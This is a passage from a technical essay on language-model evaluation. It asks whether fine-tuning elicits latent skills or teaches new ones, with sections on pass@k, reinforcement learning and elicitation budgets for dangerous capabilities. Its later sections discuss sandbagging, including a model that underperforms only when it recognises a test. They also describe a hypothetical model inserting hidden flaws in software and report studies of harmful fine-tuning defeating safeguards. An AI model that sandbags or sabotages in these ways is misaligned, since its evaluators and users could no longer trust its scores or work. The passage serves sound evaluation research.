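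The older models seem to have known much of the MMLU material already and to have been bad at multiple-choice questions. An evaluator who used one of them as the baseline for a newer model would find a negative excess, and might still conclude that the examples had taught everything. Dominguez-Olmedo and colleagues used two other tests, ARC and HellaSwag, to separate knowledge from skill with the format. These tests normally score a model by which answer it finds the most likely continuation of the question. Scored that way, newer models had no significant lead. When the researchers listed the options and asked for a letter instead, the newer models led by 12 points on ARC and 11 on HellaSwag. After all the models had trained on the MMLU preparation questions, the two groups were within 1.5 points of each other on both tests. When the researchers scored MMLU itself without the letters, the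 newer models' lead almost disappeared without any training.

The GSM8K results are harder to interpret. The 600,000 problems contained about 200 million tokens, and the models trained on them three times, which is enough to teach a good deal of school mathematics. Equal scores after that much practice don't show that all the models could do the mathematics beforehand.

This matters little for the researchers' goal of comparing models fairly. Their procedure, now called train-before-test, works whether the training elicits a skill or teaches it, as long as every model gets enough training. To check this, they gave copies of the older models extra practice, which put the copies 8.6 points ahead of the originals on MMLU and 22.3 points ahead on GSM8K. After both groups were trained further, the two groups differed by only 0.6 points on each test. The researchers acknowledge that the method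 assumes saturation, meaning that models must train until earlier practice no longer gives any of them an advantage. An evaluator looking for a latent ability needs nearly the opposite, a training budget too small to teach the skill.

Training that doesn't match the test can also leave a gap that looks like a difference in skill. On MMLU-Pro, a harder version of MMLU with ten options per question, the newer models' lead fell only from 3.6 points to 2.4 after training. Most of the training questions had four options. When the researchers cut the test questions to four options as well, training reduced the lead from 4.9 points to 1.6, and the remaining lead was no longer significant.

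### Rankings after equal preparation

In *Train-before-Test Harmonizes Language Model Rankings*, Zhang, Dominguez-Olmedo and Hardt (2026) applied the procedure to 24 benchmarks and 61 models of up to 14 billion parameters. They fine-tuned each model separately for each benchmark, on up to 50,000 examples, and tested whether the benchmarks then ranked the models in the same order.

Zhang and colleagues measured agreement between benchmarks with Kendall's tau, the share of model pairs that two benchmarks put in the same order minus the share they put in opposite orders. The average rose from 0.52 before fine-tuning to 0.76 after, which means that agreement rose from about 76% of model pairs to about 88% if there were no ties. Tau increased for 274 of the 276 pairs of benchmarks. A single factor accounted for 86% of the variation in scores, up from 70%. The analysis left out six benchmarks that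 behaved oddly in fine-tuning, for example because more than a fifth of the models failed to improve, so agreement might be lower on tests that are harder to train for.

They say that scores after training measure a model's "potential", and they have some evidence that this potential exists before fine-tuning. Base models that better predicted new text from Wikipedia and other sites before fine-tuning usually ranked higher on the benchmarks afterwards, with an average tau of 0.78. The relationship was much weaker for models already trained to follow instructions, at 0.51.

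Rankings can't show how much of a gain was elicited and how much was taught, though. If fine-tuning had added the same ten points of new skill to every model, the order would be the same as if it had added none. Potential also includes whatever makes a model quick to learn. An evaluator can still use the rankings to estimate how well a model should score after fine-tuning. If a base model ends up far below others that predict text equally well, it may have had a bad training run, or something may still be holding it back.

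### The lead of fine-tuned models over their base

The weaker model in the comparison can be the base model that the stronger one was built from. Wang and Heckel compared fine-tuned mathematics models with their base models in this way and found that giving both the same preparation nearly erased the fine-tuned models' 27-point average lead. The exception was a model trained on a much stronger model's answers, which kept its lead. A lead that remains after equal preparation is a better candidate for a taught gain than the original lead was.

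Preparing the models with only one solved problem could teach them very little, so the results are easier to interpret than those from 600,000 worked problems. In a pair of Llama models with three billion parameters, this preparation cut the fine-tuned version's lead from 49.4 points to 5.75 on MATH500, and from 14.6 to 2.9 on OlympiadBench, a harder test.

The size of the fall is less certain than it looks, because the original scores came from other groups' papers. On MATH500, the fine-tuned Llama model scored 46.3% after the preparation, compared with a published score of 50.0% before it. The training may have made the model slightly worse, or Wang and Heckel may have tested it differently. Measuring all four scores with the same set-up would make the comparison cleaner.

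The result of supervised training can also depend heavily on the dataset. Wang and Heckel fine-tuned a small mathematics model on 1,000 examples from each of four datasets, and its MATH500 score varied by more than 16 points depending on which one they used. With their own method, which uses one solved problem, changing that problem moved the score by less than 1 point. The 25-point excess might therefore be quite different if the 500 laboratory solutions came from another source, or it might stay about the same, since a better set of solutions could help both models equally. The evaluator can find out only by repeating the comparison with several datasets.

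For one small model on GSM8K, supervised preparation and testing took about 32 times as long as testing alone. Wang and Heckel's method, which rewards the most common answer, took 6.6 times as long, but it doesn't suit tasks such as programming, where two correct programs can look completely different.

### Fine-tuning checkpoints of one model

Snell, Wallace and colleagues (2024) made the comparison with checkpoints in *Predicting Emergent Capabilities by Finetuning*. On some tests, models score no better than guessing until they reach a certain level of general ability, then begin to improve. Researchers call this emergence. To predict when it would happen, Snell and colleagues fine-tuned checkpoints that hadn't reached that point.

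They measured a checkpoint's general ability by its pretraining loss L, which falls as the model gets better at predicting text, and described its accuracy on a test as

accuracy = A × max(E − L, 0) + B

B is the score from guessing, A is how quickly accuracy rises afterwards, and E is the loss at which it starts to rise. Fine-tuning raised E, so the skill appeared in weaker checkpoints, and more examples raised it further. With D examples, the point of emergence followed

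E(D) = k log(D)^a + C

where k, a and C are constants fitted for each test. The table uses invented values (k = 0.005, a = 2, C = 1.80, and natural logarithms) to show how the formula works.

| Fine-tuning examples | 5 | 50 | 500 | 5,000 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Highest loss at which the skill appears | 1.81 | 1.88 | 1.99 | 2.16 |

A checkpoint with a loss of 1.95 would still score at chance after training on 50 examples and would start to improve at about 240. A weaker one, with a loss of 2.10, would need about 2,300 examples to start improving.

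To predict when the skill would appear without fine-tuning, the researchers set D to the number of examples in an ordinary prompt. They fitted the formula to checkpoints of a three-billion-parameter OpenLLaMA model, which scored at or near the guessing level, and checked it against larger models. On all four tests, the prediction was within 0.1 of the true loss. They could make it using models trained with about a quarter of the compute at which the skill appeared for MMLU and GSM8K, and about half for the other two tests. On a hard programming test, where Llama 2 with 70 billion parameters solved 0.16% of problems, they predicted that the skill would appear at around 325 billion parameters. Nobody can check that figure without training a larger model on the same data.

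Dominguez-Olmedo and colleagues found a similar shift in a different set of models. On MMLU, the skill first appeared at about 1.3 × 10²² operations of pretraining compute. Fine-tuning on 6,400 examples lowered that to 5.6 × 10²¹, and fine-tuning on 64,000 lowered it to 5.6 × 10²⁰, about 1/23 of the original amount.

E kept changing as the number of examples grew, so the weakest checkpoint that seemed to have the skill depended on how many examples it got. These results count against a sharp line between elicited and taught gains. If some checkpoints had the skill and the rest lacked it, a little fine-tuning should bring it out in the first group, and somewhat more should make no difference to the second. E would then jump and stay the same until there was enough data to teach the skill from scratch. The results fit the view that the distinction is a matter of degree, relative to a budget.

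The formula can only produce a smooth curve, so a good fit can't rule out a small jump between the sizes the researchers tried. A test score also averages over many problems, each of which could have its own sharp threshold. Snell and colleagues leave open whether fine-tuning brings out latent abilities or speeds up a change inside the model that more pretraining would have produced.

Their side experiments give mixed evidence about how much of the skill the weaker checkpoints already had. Training a very small adapter moved the point of emergence about as far as training all the weights did, as one might expect if little was missing. But a trained prefix, a string of optimised artificial tokens placed before the question, hardly moved it, although it improved the models that already had the skill. If the weaker checkpoints had the skill ready for use, a good prefix should have brought out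 some of it. However, longer prefixes made training unstable, so a better-designed one might have worked.

### Do stronger models just learn faster?

The most serious objection to the comparison is that a stronger model may gain more from the same examples because it is better at learning. Some or all of the 25-point excess could then have been taught rather than elicited.

Models seem to differ in how much they gain from the same training. *No Second Run* (2026) describes a measure of "learning aptitude", in which researchers fine-tune different base models on the same data and record how much the score rises with each tenfold increase in examples. They also compare how much data each model needs to reach the same score. They report that base models' scores don't fully capture how much checkpoints can improve in post-training.

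*LIMO* (2025) compares two 32-billion-parameter Qwen models of the same design after both were trained on the same small set of worked solutions. The earlier model scored 10.0% on AIME 2024, a difficult mathematics competition, and 60.4% on MATH500. The later model, which had better mathematics and programming data in its pretraining, scored 57.1% and 94.8%. The researchers conclude that richer knowledge from pretraining let the later model make better use of a few examples. However, these are scores after training rather than gains, and a later model that was only a faster learner, with no more latent knowledge, could have produced the same result.

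An evaluator can try to measure learning speed separately by training both models on a skill that neither can already have. In the laboratory case, the skill could be troubleshooting experiments on an organism whose biology the evaluator has made up. If 500 examples raise both models' scores by 15 points, faster learning doesn't explain the stronger model's excess gain. If they raise the smaller model's score by 15 points and the stronger model's by 30, then up to 30 points of the stronger model's original 40-point gain could have been taught, leaving only 10 points to explain.

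This correction is probably too small. In Marosi and Antal's chess experiments, earlier training helped models learn the real rule for answering a check much more than it helped them learn a scrambled one. Similarly, the stronger laboratory model may learn real biology quickly because it already knows a lot of related biology, which would not help it learn about a fictional organism. People would disagree about whether that related knowledge is part of the skill or preparation for learning it, so measuring it more precisely would not settle how to label the gain.

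### Baselines near the floor

A model can also be too weak to serve as a baseline. If it can't understand the questions, its score will stay near zero or chance, no matter how much the examples would teach a more capable model. The excess will then be nearly as large as the stronger model's whole gain, so almost any gain will look elicited.

A model can also improve while its score on a hard test stays near zero. *Rethinking Generalization in Reasoning SFT* (2026) tracked a Qwen2.5 base model as it trained on worked mathematics solutions. Its MATH500 score rose from 3.9% to 33.6% in the first 20 steps and reached 38.0% by step 640. Its score on AIME 2024, a harder test, never exceeded 1.7% over the same period, so an evaluator who used only AIME would have concluded that the training did nothing.

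A weak model sometimes learns a useless shortcut. When Wang and Heckel left out the one solved problem and rewarded a small Qwen model only for agreeing with itself, it diagnosed appendicitis in 99.93% of clinical cases and scored 25%. The training worked when they included the solved problem. We can infer very little from the collapse about how much medicine the model knew.

To avoid a floor effect, the evaluator can add easier problems on which the baseline already has some success, or choose a baseline closer to the stronger model. The evaluator can also give a weak model more help. *No Second Run* allowed different amounts of fine-tuning for checkpoints from different stages of training, because early ones were worse at following instructions. It also tested each model under several protocols and kept the best score. With such adjustments, the two models no longer get identical training,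 but the baseline's score is more likely to reflect its knowledge.

Identical training can still favor one model over another, since the same learning rate may suit one better. Dominguez-Olmedo and colleagues checked for this by giving the newer models the best of five learning rates while the older ones kept their original settings. On MMLU, this only moved the newer models from half a point behind the older ones to half a point ahead.

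### A baseline with part of the skill

The opposite problem arises when the baseline model already has some of the skill. The smaller laboratory model solved 10% of the problems before training, so some of its 15-point gain may also have been elicited. Subtracting all 15 points from the stronger model's gain would then remove some elicited points and make the training look more like teaching than it was. The same may be true of the small reference model that Taylor and colleagues used, which gained 10 points from one demonstration.

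Combining controls can reduce the error. Training on format examples alone took the stronger model from 30% to 48%. Suppose the same examples take the smaller model from 10% to 18%. That leaves 22 points of the stronger model's gain and 7 points of the smaller model's gain unexplained by format, a difference of 15 points. Adding the 18 points from format, 33 of the stronger model's 40 points would look elicited, compared with 25 in the original calculation. The estimate still depends on the scale, and the smaller model's last 7 points could include some elicited skill.

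The ideal baseline would be the same size as the stronger model and have the same training, minus the material on the skill. It would follow instructions and learn new things about as well as the stronger model, so neither learning speed nor the floor would distort the comparison. O'Brien and colleagues built filtered models that are close to this, but making one for each evaluation would mean repeating the pretraining, which few evaluators could afford.

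### A network with no pretraining

The most extreme baseline is a network with the same design as the stronger model but random weights. It has no skills to elicit, so any gain must come from the fine-tuning data and training process. If it reaches nearly the same score as the pretrained model, the data were enough to teach the task.

*Controlled Evaluation of EEG Foundation Models* (2026) made this comparison for models that interpret recordings of the brain's electrical activity. After full fine-tuning, the pretrained model outperformed its random twin on average in 23 of 30 comparisons. Its advantage was more than twice the usual variation between training runs in only 5 comparisons, and the random twin was ahead by that much in one. So in most cases pretraining added little that the researchers could distinguish from noise, and fine-tuning could teach most of the task from scratch. But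 they used one training schedule throughout, and tuning the learning rate for each model would have increased the pretrained models' advantage on average.

Language models are different because a network with random weights can't read the question, as in Vergara-Browne and colleagues' experiment on GSM8K. On almost any language test, the pretrained model would score far above the random one after the same training, even if it had learned the subject only from the fine-tuning examples. A random baseline is therefore most useful to an evaluator when it does well, as on a test like the tic-tac-toe game, where copying a few moves is enough to win.

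## Could the untrained model already succeed if given many attempts?

The evaluator wants to know what the model could do before training, and a weaker model is only a stand-in for it. The evaluator can also let the untrained model try each problem hundreds of times. If it occasionally solves a problem that the trained model solves reliably, it could already solve that problem before training.

### Counting successes over many attempts

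The usual measure is pass@k, the chance that at least one of k sampled answers is correct. If a model solves a problem with probability p on each independent attempt, then

pass@k = 1 − (1 − p)^k

A model with a 1% chance per attempt has a 63% chance of at least one success in 100 attempts.

However, more attempts also give a model more chances to guess correctly. A model that guesses at random among four options has a 94% chance of being right at least once in 10 attempts. The comparison should therefore use tasks whose answers are hard to guess, such as writing a program that must pass a set of tests.

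Nobody knows p exactly, so the evaluator has to estimate pass@k from a sample. *Evaluating Large Language Models Trained on Code* (2021) gives the standard estimator for n attempts, of which c are correct:

pass@k ≈ 1 − C(n − c, k) / C(n, k)

C(n, k) is the number of ways to choose k attempts from n, so the fraction is the share of those choices that contain no correct attempts. If 2 of 200 attempts are correct, the estimate for k = 100 is 75%. Putting the observed success rate of 1% into the first formula would give 63%, and estimates made that way are too low on average.

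Benchmarks average pass@k over many problems, so two models with the same score on one attempt can differ greatly when given ten. A model that always solves half the problems and never solves the rest still scores 50%, while one that solves each problem half the time scores 99.9%.

### Base models overtake their trained versions

*Does Reinforcement Learning Really Incentivize Reasoning Capacity in LLMs* (Yue, Chen and colleagues, 2025) compared models before and after reinforcement learning that rewarded correct answers. The mathematics experiments used Llama 3.1 with 8 billion parameters and Qwen2.5 models with 7 to 32 billion. The six mathematics benchmarks ranged from the school problems in GSM8K to the AIME 2024 competition.

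The trained models did better with one attempt, but the base models overtook them on all six benchmarks when given tens or hundreds of attempts. On one of them, Minerva, the 32-billion-parameter base model was about 9 points ahead at 128 attempts. Tests of programming and of mathematics with images showed the same pattern.

On AIME 2024, Yue and colleagues found almost no problems that the models trained with reinforcement learning solved but their base models never did, which suggests that the training taught few new solutions. For two of the problems, they also measured how likely the base model was to write the trained model's solutions, and found those solutions typical of its own output. A model trained on the output of DeepSeek's R1 did stay well above its base model at every number of attempts tested. They conclude that training on a stronger model's solutions can teach new ways of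 reasoning, but that the reinforcement learning they tested did not.

Chen, Zheng and colleagues found similar crossovers when they trained a Qwen mathematics model with seven billion parameters (*Understanding Diversity Collapse in RLVR via the Lens of Overtraining*, 2026). The table gives the model's pass@k scores in percent.

| Attempts per problem | 1 | 4 | 8 | 16 | 64 | 256 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
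| MATH500, base model | 64.5 | 83.8 | 88.2 | 90.8 | 94.0 | 96.2 |
| MATH500, trained model | 77.5 | 84.6 | 86.6 | 88.3 | 91.0 | 93.0 |
| AIME 2025, base model | 7.4 | 16.0 | 20.9 | 26.4 | 36.9 | 53.3 |
| AIME 2025, trained model | 10.8 | 19.1 | 22.6 | 26.3 | 36.2 | 46.7 |

The base model overtakes the trained one between 4 and 8 attempts on MATH500, and between 8 and 16 on AIME 2025. Neither test is ideal, because this Qwen model seems to have memorised much of MATH500 and AIME 2025 has only 30 problems. The gap on AIME 2025 at 256 attempts is two problems.

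### Correct answers from bad reasoning

Critics of these comparisons object that pass@k counts a correct answer however the model reached it. Every AIME answer is a whole number from 0 to 999, so a model guessing at random would answer 23% of the problems correctly at least once in 256 attempts, and 64% in 1,024. Real models don't guess at random, but flawed reasoning can still narrow the choice to a few plausible numbers. *Curriculum Reinforcement Learning Can Incentivize Reasoning Capacity in LLMs* (Cai, Fang and colleagues, 2026) cites studies that judged the reasoning as well as the answer and reached more favourable conclusions about reinforcement learning.

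To check for lucky guesses, Yue and colleagues read the solutions to problems that a model answered correctly less than 5% of the time. On GSM8K, the base model had at least one sound solution for 24 of 25 such problems. On AIME 2024, it had one for 5 of 6, leaving out an unclear case. The trained model's figures were 23 of 25 and 4 of 6. Lucky guesses therefore explain little of the GSM8K result, but six AIME problems are too few to show whether the same is true of hard tests. The programming results are more convincing, because a wrong program rarely passes all its tests by luck.

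### New solutions hidden by losses

An average can also fall while a model learns to solve new problems, if it loses the ability to solve others. Chen and colleagues tracked the problems that their base model had failed in all 256 attempts. Early in training, the model became able to solve some of them, but it lost the ability to solve a larger number of others.

Chance may account for some of the newly solved problems. If a model's success rate on a problem is 0.3%, it has a 46% chance of failing 256 times in a row, and another 256 attempts by the same model would more likely than not produce a solution.

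Another of their experiments is harder to attribute to chance. They trained the model only on problems where all eight of its sampled answers were wrong. The training signal consisted entirely of penalties for wrong answers and included no solutions. The model's pass@256, the share of problems it solves at least once in 256 attempts, still rose above the base model's on difficult benchmarks.

Zhou (2026), in *When RLVR Shrinks the Reasoning Boundary*, offers an explanation for the losses. If the model's success rate on a problem is 1% and training samples eight answers at a time, about 92% of the groups of eight contain no correct answer, so training rarely has a success to reinforce. Meanwhile, updates from other problems make the model more confident in its usual answers, and the rare solution can disappear. In Zhou's experiments on a Qwen model, the losses occurred mainly on problems the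 model rarely solved. Keeping the model close to its original behaviour on those problems improved its results with one attempt and with many.

An evaluator should compare the two models problem by problem. Even if the base model has a higher average success rate than the trained model when both get 256 attempts, it may still fail some problems that the trained model can solve. Those are the problems that training might have taught the model to solve.

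### Can reinforcement learning build new skills?

Yue and colleagues left open whether a larger training effort could take a model beyond its base. *ProRL*, another 2025 paper, argues that it can. According to *How New Reasoning Strategies Emerge in RL Post-Training* (Abdulsalam, Patel and Saxe, 2026), *ProRL* claims that prolonged reinforcement learning can let a model solve problems that its base model could not solve even with extensive sampling. *From Base Rollouts to RL Reasoning* (2026) infers that the opposite conclusion, that reinforcement learning cannot do this, holds only for the training methods and durations tested so far.

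Abdulsalam and colleagues also ran one of the experiments that provide the strongest evidence for new skills. They trained a network from scratch to rewrite strings of symbols, so they knew exactly what was in its training data. One rule might turn "ae" into "c", and another "bc" into "a". The network then had to reduce a long string to a single symbol using at most 256 tokens. On the harder problems, applying one rule at a time exceeded that limit.

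The test used 16 problems at each of five levels of difficulty. With 1,024 attempts per problem, the untrained network solved 10 problems at the easiest level, 3 at the next, 1 at the third and none at the two hardest. After reinforcement learning, the network could reliably solve problems at the hardest levels within 16 attempts.

By checking every step, the researchers saw that the network had begun to combine rules, for example by turning "bae" directly into "a". Its pretraining had contained only single-rule steps, and the reward depended only on the final symbol and on writing the steps in the right format. The researchers found a similar effect in a four-billion-parameter Qwen model that simplified logic circuits. Within 16 attempts, the trained model found valid shortcuts that the original model rarely found in 1,024 attempts.

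This is good evidence that the shortcuts were new, but weaker evidence that the untrained network couldn't solve the problems at all. The problems were hard because of the token limit, and with longer answers the untrained network might have solved many of them one rule at a time.

### Combining skills the model already has

Yuan, Chen and colleagues (2025), in *From f(x) and g(x) to f(g(x))*, ran the experiment mentioned earlier, in which models that knew f and g learned to work out f(g(x)). The functions changed strings of letters. After reinforcement learning on some combinations, the model could also handle longer chains than any it had trained on. The skill carried over to a different task for which the model had learned only the separate operations. Ordinary supervised training on the same data produced none of these results.

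In a blog post on the same work, Yuan and colleagues add that reinforcement learning on single functions was not enough, because the model had to practise at least simple combinations of functions. They also argue that the pass@k evidence that reinforcement learning doesn't teach new skills comes from tasks the base model could already do fairly well, which left little for training to add.

Practising single steps can sometimes be enough, though. Wang, Li and colleagues (2026) point out in *New Skills or Sharper Primitives?* that small improvements multiply over a chain of steps. If a model gets each of five independent steps right 30% of the time, it solves the whole problem 0.24% of the time. Raising each step to 70% raises the total to 17%.

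One study trained models on single operations in four artificial systems, including a cipher and a Rubik's Cube, and tested them on problems with two to five operations. Before training, the models had failed some of these problems in all 128 attempts. After training, they had a success rate of at least one in eight on 22.6% of those problems, and their average success rate on that 22.6% was about 60%.

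Wang and colleagues call this a new capability because, in their view, a model lacks a capability if exhaustive sampling never produces a solution. But 128 attempts are not exhaustive. A model with a success rate of 0.24% has a 27% chance of solving the problem in 128 attempts and a 91% chance in 1,000. With 1,000 attempts, the same improvement would usually count as elicitation, because the solution would be within what Li and Liu call the model's accessible support.

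Other composition experiments had less success:

- *OMEGA* (2025) reports that reinforcement learning made models good at separate mathematical skills, often above 69% accuracy, but they mostly failed when a problem required two skills together.
- In *Select and Improve* (2026), reinforcement learning on chains of three to five subproblems helped only if the model had already seen worked examples of two-part chains. Without them it did not improve at all, although it could solve the subproblems separately.
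- In *Compositional Self-Improvement* (2026), direct reinforcement learning on chains of four string functions stayed below 3% accuracy. Supervised practice on combinations first took the model to about 40%, and reinforcement learning then raised it to about 50% with half as much training in total.

These results probably differ in part because reinforcement learning needs an occasional success to reward. Yuan and colleagues' model may have combined two functions correctly often enough to get started, unlike the models that stayed near zero. *Atomic Skills are the Prerequisite* supports part of this explanation, since it found that reinforcement learning produced a combined skill only in models that had first mastered its components. Supervised training on the combined task produced 90% accuracy on familiar facts and reasoning paths but only 18% on new ones, so a high score after fine-tuning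 can also reflect memorised combinations.

*RL Grokking Recipe* (2025) describes models that learned programming tasks they had almost never solved before training and could combine the resulting skills. They still solved almost none of the problems that needed a qualitatively different approach, so there may be a further limit on what training can teach.

### Where the dispute stands

Papers from late 2026 still disagree. *RLVR Sharpens the Pencil, Not the Mind* (2026) concludes that reinforcement learning improves arithmetic by changing which outputs a model favours, while leaving its internal representations of reasoning errors largely unchanged. *A Critical Look at Power Sampling when Test Time Sharpening LLMs* (2026) examines the claim that cleverer sampling from a base model can replace this training. The sampling method outperformed simply favouring likely words only when the base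 model was already fairly well suited to the task.

*Scaling Large Reasoning Models beyond Human Supervision* (2026), a survey, concludes that how far reinforcement learning can extend a model depends on the base model, the task and the length of training. It adds that results often conflict because some base models suit the test better than others.

The two sides also disagree partly about words. Reinforcement learning can make a model more reliable at steps it already takes, and those steps can add up to solutions that the model would almost never have produced without that training. Some researchers call this sharpening and others call it a new skill. The composition experiments are reason enough for an evaluator not to assume that every gain from reinforcement learning was elicited. Most of this evidence comes from mathematics, programming and artificial puzzles, and from models with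 at most 32 billion parameters, so it may not apply to the largest models or to skills like laboratory troubleshooting.

### What a run of failures can show

If the untrained model solves a problem within a stated number of attempts, and the answer is hard to guess, then the solution was reachable at that budget. If it fails every time, the evaluator learns only that success is rare. The highest success rate that is compatible with n failures at 95% confidence satisfies

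(1 − p)^n = 0.05, so p ≈ 3/n

After 128 failures, the true rate could still be about 2.3%. After 1,024, it could be about 0.3%.

In the laboratory case, fine-tuning raised the number of solved problems from 60 to 140. Suppose the fine-tuned model still solves the original 60, and the evaluator gives the untrained model 300 attempts at each of the 80 newly solved problems. If the untrained model solves 50 of them at least once, then 25 of the 40 percentage points gained came from problems it could already solve occasionally. Its success rate on each of the other 30 is probably below 1%. The 9,000 failures on those 30 problems put its average rate below about 0.03%, but its rate on a single problem could be much higher.

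Success in one of many attempts is informative only if the grading is strict. If each experiment had eight steps and the grading program checked only which step was faulty, a model that guessed at random would almost certainly succeed at least once in 300 attempts. The program should also check the remedy, and someone should read a sample of the rare successes. For multiple-choice questions, comparing the model's success rate with the rate from guessing is better than asking whether it ever succeeded. The evaluator should also shuffle the options, since a model that prefers the second option will look skilled whenever that option is correct.

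The other 15 points were not necessarily taught. Cai and colleagues trained five models with ordinary reinforcement learning, and average pass@256 on three mathematics benchmarks fell by 0.5 points. When they also gave the models 20 worked solutions from a teacher model in each of three rounds, pass@256 rose 9.8 points above the base models' level. Sixty solutions can't have contained much of the mathematics on those tests, but they could have shown the models better ways to approach a problem. A model may therefore need only a little training to solve some problems that it fails in all 256 attempts.

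The 3/n bound also applies only to the prompt, sampling settings and answer length that the evaluator used. Yue and colleagues gave their base models no worked examples in the prompt, and the models often produced badly formatted or nonsensical answers. Chen and colleagues accepted a correct answer in any answer box, which raised the base model's scores on every benchmark. An evaluator should therefore try better prompts, longer answers and more flexible grading before drawing strong conclusions from a failure.

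More attempts help least when the same obstacle, such as a refusal or a password lock, blocks all of them.

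## Is ease of teaching the quantity that matters for dangerous capabilities?

If 500 examples make a model good at a dangerous task, the model is equally useful to someone who wants to misuse it whether the examples taught the skill or brought it out. That person cares about how much effort and how many resources the fine-tuning takes. Evaluators of dangerous capabilities could therefore stop splitting gains into elicited and taught parts and instead measure teachability, meaning how high a model's score rises for a given amount of data, compute and expertise.

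Some safety documents accept the premise of this argument. Google DeepMind's *An Approach to Technical AGI Safety and Security* defines capability elicitation as finding the score that people could probably reach with about as much fine-tuning, prompting or extra computation as a motivated bad actor would use. The EU's *Code of Practice for GPAI Safety Security* (2025) similarly commits signatories to matching the elicitation abilities of the relevant misuse actors.

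Neither document concludes that the source of a gain is irrelevant. Donoway and colleagues argue that it matters for safety, because teaching a missing skill is harder than eliciting a latent one, and the difficulty is more predictable. Someone who thinks ease of teaching is what matters can reply that an evaluator who measures the difficulty directly doesn't need to infer it from the skill's source.

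### The best score for each budget

The proposal amounts to reporting a function:

S(d, c, e) = the highest score that someone can reach with at most d training examples, c hours of computing and expertise e

When d is zero, S is the best score that prompting and tools can produce. S never falls as the budget grows, even if a particular training run makes the model worse, because evaluators don't have to use the whole budget. They can also use the function in reverse to find the smallest budget that reaches a chosen score. Converting everything to dollars would give a single curve, but it would hide that some training data can't be bought.

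Researchers have published similar curves for other kinds of budget. *Dynamic Risk Assessments for Offensive Cybersecurity Agents* (2025) compares several ways of improving an AI agent with equal compute and shows which works best at each budget. It uses different scoring for attackers who can retry and attackers who get only one attempt. *Statistical Estimation of Adversarial Risk in Large Language Models under Best-of-N Sampling* (2026) uses small samples to predict how many attempts an attacker needs to reach a target success rate. Two attackers who do equally well on one attempt can need very different numbers of attempts to reach that target.

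A score at one training budget can be badly misleading. In *A Few Steps Further*, Zloczower, Lenga and colleagues (2026) tested six defences against harmful fine-tuning on four models whose weights anyone can download. They kept training for three passes through the data at each of three learning rates, for a total of 72 runs. In every run, the model was more harmful at the end than at the start. On one Llama model at the highest learning rate, all six defended versions finished almost as harmful as the undefended one. However, one defence kept harmfulness low throughout training on one model. Some runs also damaged the model's general ability.

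These scores probably depended more on the models' willingness to help than on their skill. But the same problem applies to skill, because an attacker who has the weights decides how long to train. An evaluator who stopped early would have overestimated how hard the attack is.

Developers rarely publish even one point on such a curve. *Open Technical Problems in Open-Weight AI Model Risk Management* (2026) reviewed the documentation of popular language models that ten organisations released in 2025 and found that only OpenAI's gpt-oss came with tests of harmful modification.

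### Which of two models is riskier?

Suppose an evaluator fine-tunes two models for the same dangerous task, with the same compute and expertise, and gets these results:

| Training examples | 0 | 50 | 200 | 500 | 10,000 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Model A | 20% | 22% | 24% | 26% | 40% |
| Model B | 5% | 10% | 35% | 60% | 65% |

The curves cross at about 100 examples. If both developers offer only a chat service, model A is riskier, because its users start at 20%. If both publish their weights and an attacker can collect 500 good examples, model B is much riskier. If the attacker can find only 50, model A is riskier again, even though anyone can fine-tune either model.

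Real models can probably switch ranks in the same way. *On Predicting the Post-training Potential of Pre-trained LLMs* (2026) compared base models' accuracy on widely used knowledge tests with their scores after instruction tuning on HealthBench, a test of open-ended medical answers. The correlation was weak, so a model's score before training may be a poor guide to its rank afterwards.

To compare the models across many possible attackers, the evaluator needs to estimate how many attackers have the resources for each budget. *An Example Safety Case for Safeguards Against Misuse* (2025) takes a similar approach to time. It uses a curve of a novice's chance of success after a given amount of time and a distribution of how long novices would keep trying.

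Suppose that of 100 would-be attackers, 90 can only write prompts, 9 can collect 50 examples and 1 can collect 500. Their average score would be about 20% with model A and 6% with model B, which makes model A look more than three times as risky.

That average assumes everyone works alone. Tse, Galeev and colleagues (2026) point out in *Frontier Open-Weight AI Risk Management Framework* that people can pass on a maliciously fine-tuned model, so one person's work can reach many users. If the attacker with 500 examples published the result, all 100 would have a model that scores 60% (model B) or 26% (model A). For open-weight models, the budget that matters may therefore be that of the best-equipped person willing to share.

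### What people could do with a model and what it might do itself

Redwood Research distinguishes two purposes of elicitation. Human-bounding elicitation sets an upper limit on what a human adversary could achieve by prompting a model, giving it tools or fine-tuning it. Generalization-bounding elicitation sets an upper limit on what the model itself might do if something it encounters in deployment unlocks dangerous behaviour.

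Ease of teaching is the right measure when the adversary is human, as long as the red team is more capable than the adversary. In Redwood's example, a red team of 100 full-time contractors has more people than the likely combined pool of lone-wolf terrorists, and each contractor is probably more skilled. If such a team, with at least as much data and compute, can get model B only to 60%, the adversary is unlikely to do better with the same methods. This holds regardless of how much of that 60% the model learned from the training.

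*Safety case template for frontier AI* (2024) similarly calls sandbagging less relevant when a safety case deals strictly with misuse. An exception is a model that underperforms only when it recognises a test, since it might fool the red team and still help a real attacker.

How easily a model can be taught a skill does not show what it might do on its own. Suppose a company uses a model to write software and worries that it might insert hidden flaws. Fine-tuning on 500 examples raises the model's success rate at this in tests from 5% to 60%, but the deployed model will not have been trained on those examples. If the examples taught the skill, the deployed model can probably succeed about 5% of the time. If they brought out a latent skill, it may be able to succeed 60% of the time whenever something leads it to try. The curve of score against fine-tuning budget is the same in both cases,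 so the evaluator still needs controls, such as fine-tuning on data that leave out the skill.

The curve can also be too low for this purpose. Redwood notes that AI agents on one research benchmark checked their scores about eight times as often as human participants. If a model works best in ways that people would not think to demonstrate, fine-tuning on human examples could leave it below its best performance.

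### Other cases where the source of a gain matters

Users can't fine-tune a model that its developer offers only through a chat service, but they may find better prompts after release, so the score without training may not be the only one that matters. *An Approach to Technical AGI Safety and Security* cites work that improved performance on a cybersecurity benchmark by up to 20 times by adding tools and step-by-step reasoning.

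If model B's 60% came mostly from a latent skill, users might eventually get much of that score with a clever prompt. If the examples taught the skill, users would have to supply the missing material. Knowing the source of the gain therefore helps the developer estimate how far the 5% could rise without fine-tuning. The developer also needs the rest of the curve, in case someone steals the weights and fine-tunes the model.

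Whether fine-tuning elicited or taught the skill also matters when sandbagging is suspected, even though reaching 60% could take the same effort either way. If model B was deliberately hiding its skill, its low scores on other tests are suspect too, including tests nobody fine-tuned it for. There is no such reason to doubt those scores if the examples taught it the skill.

The distinction also matters for claims about what a model learned in pretraining. A developer might cite the difficulty of teaching a model a dangerous subject as evidence that filtering the training data kept the model from learning it. That difficulty also depends on how the developer trained the filtered model, as Glarou and Jaggi found, so it doesn't show how much knowledge is missing. Someone trying to teach the model the subject would face the same difficulty whatever its cause.

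### Whose budget should the evaluator use?

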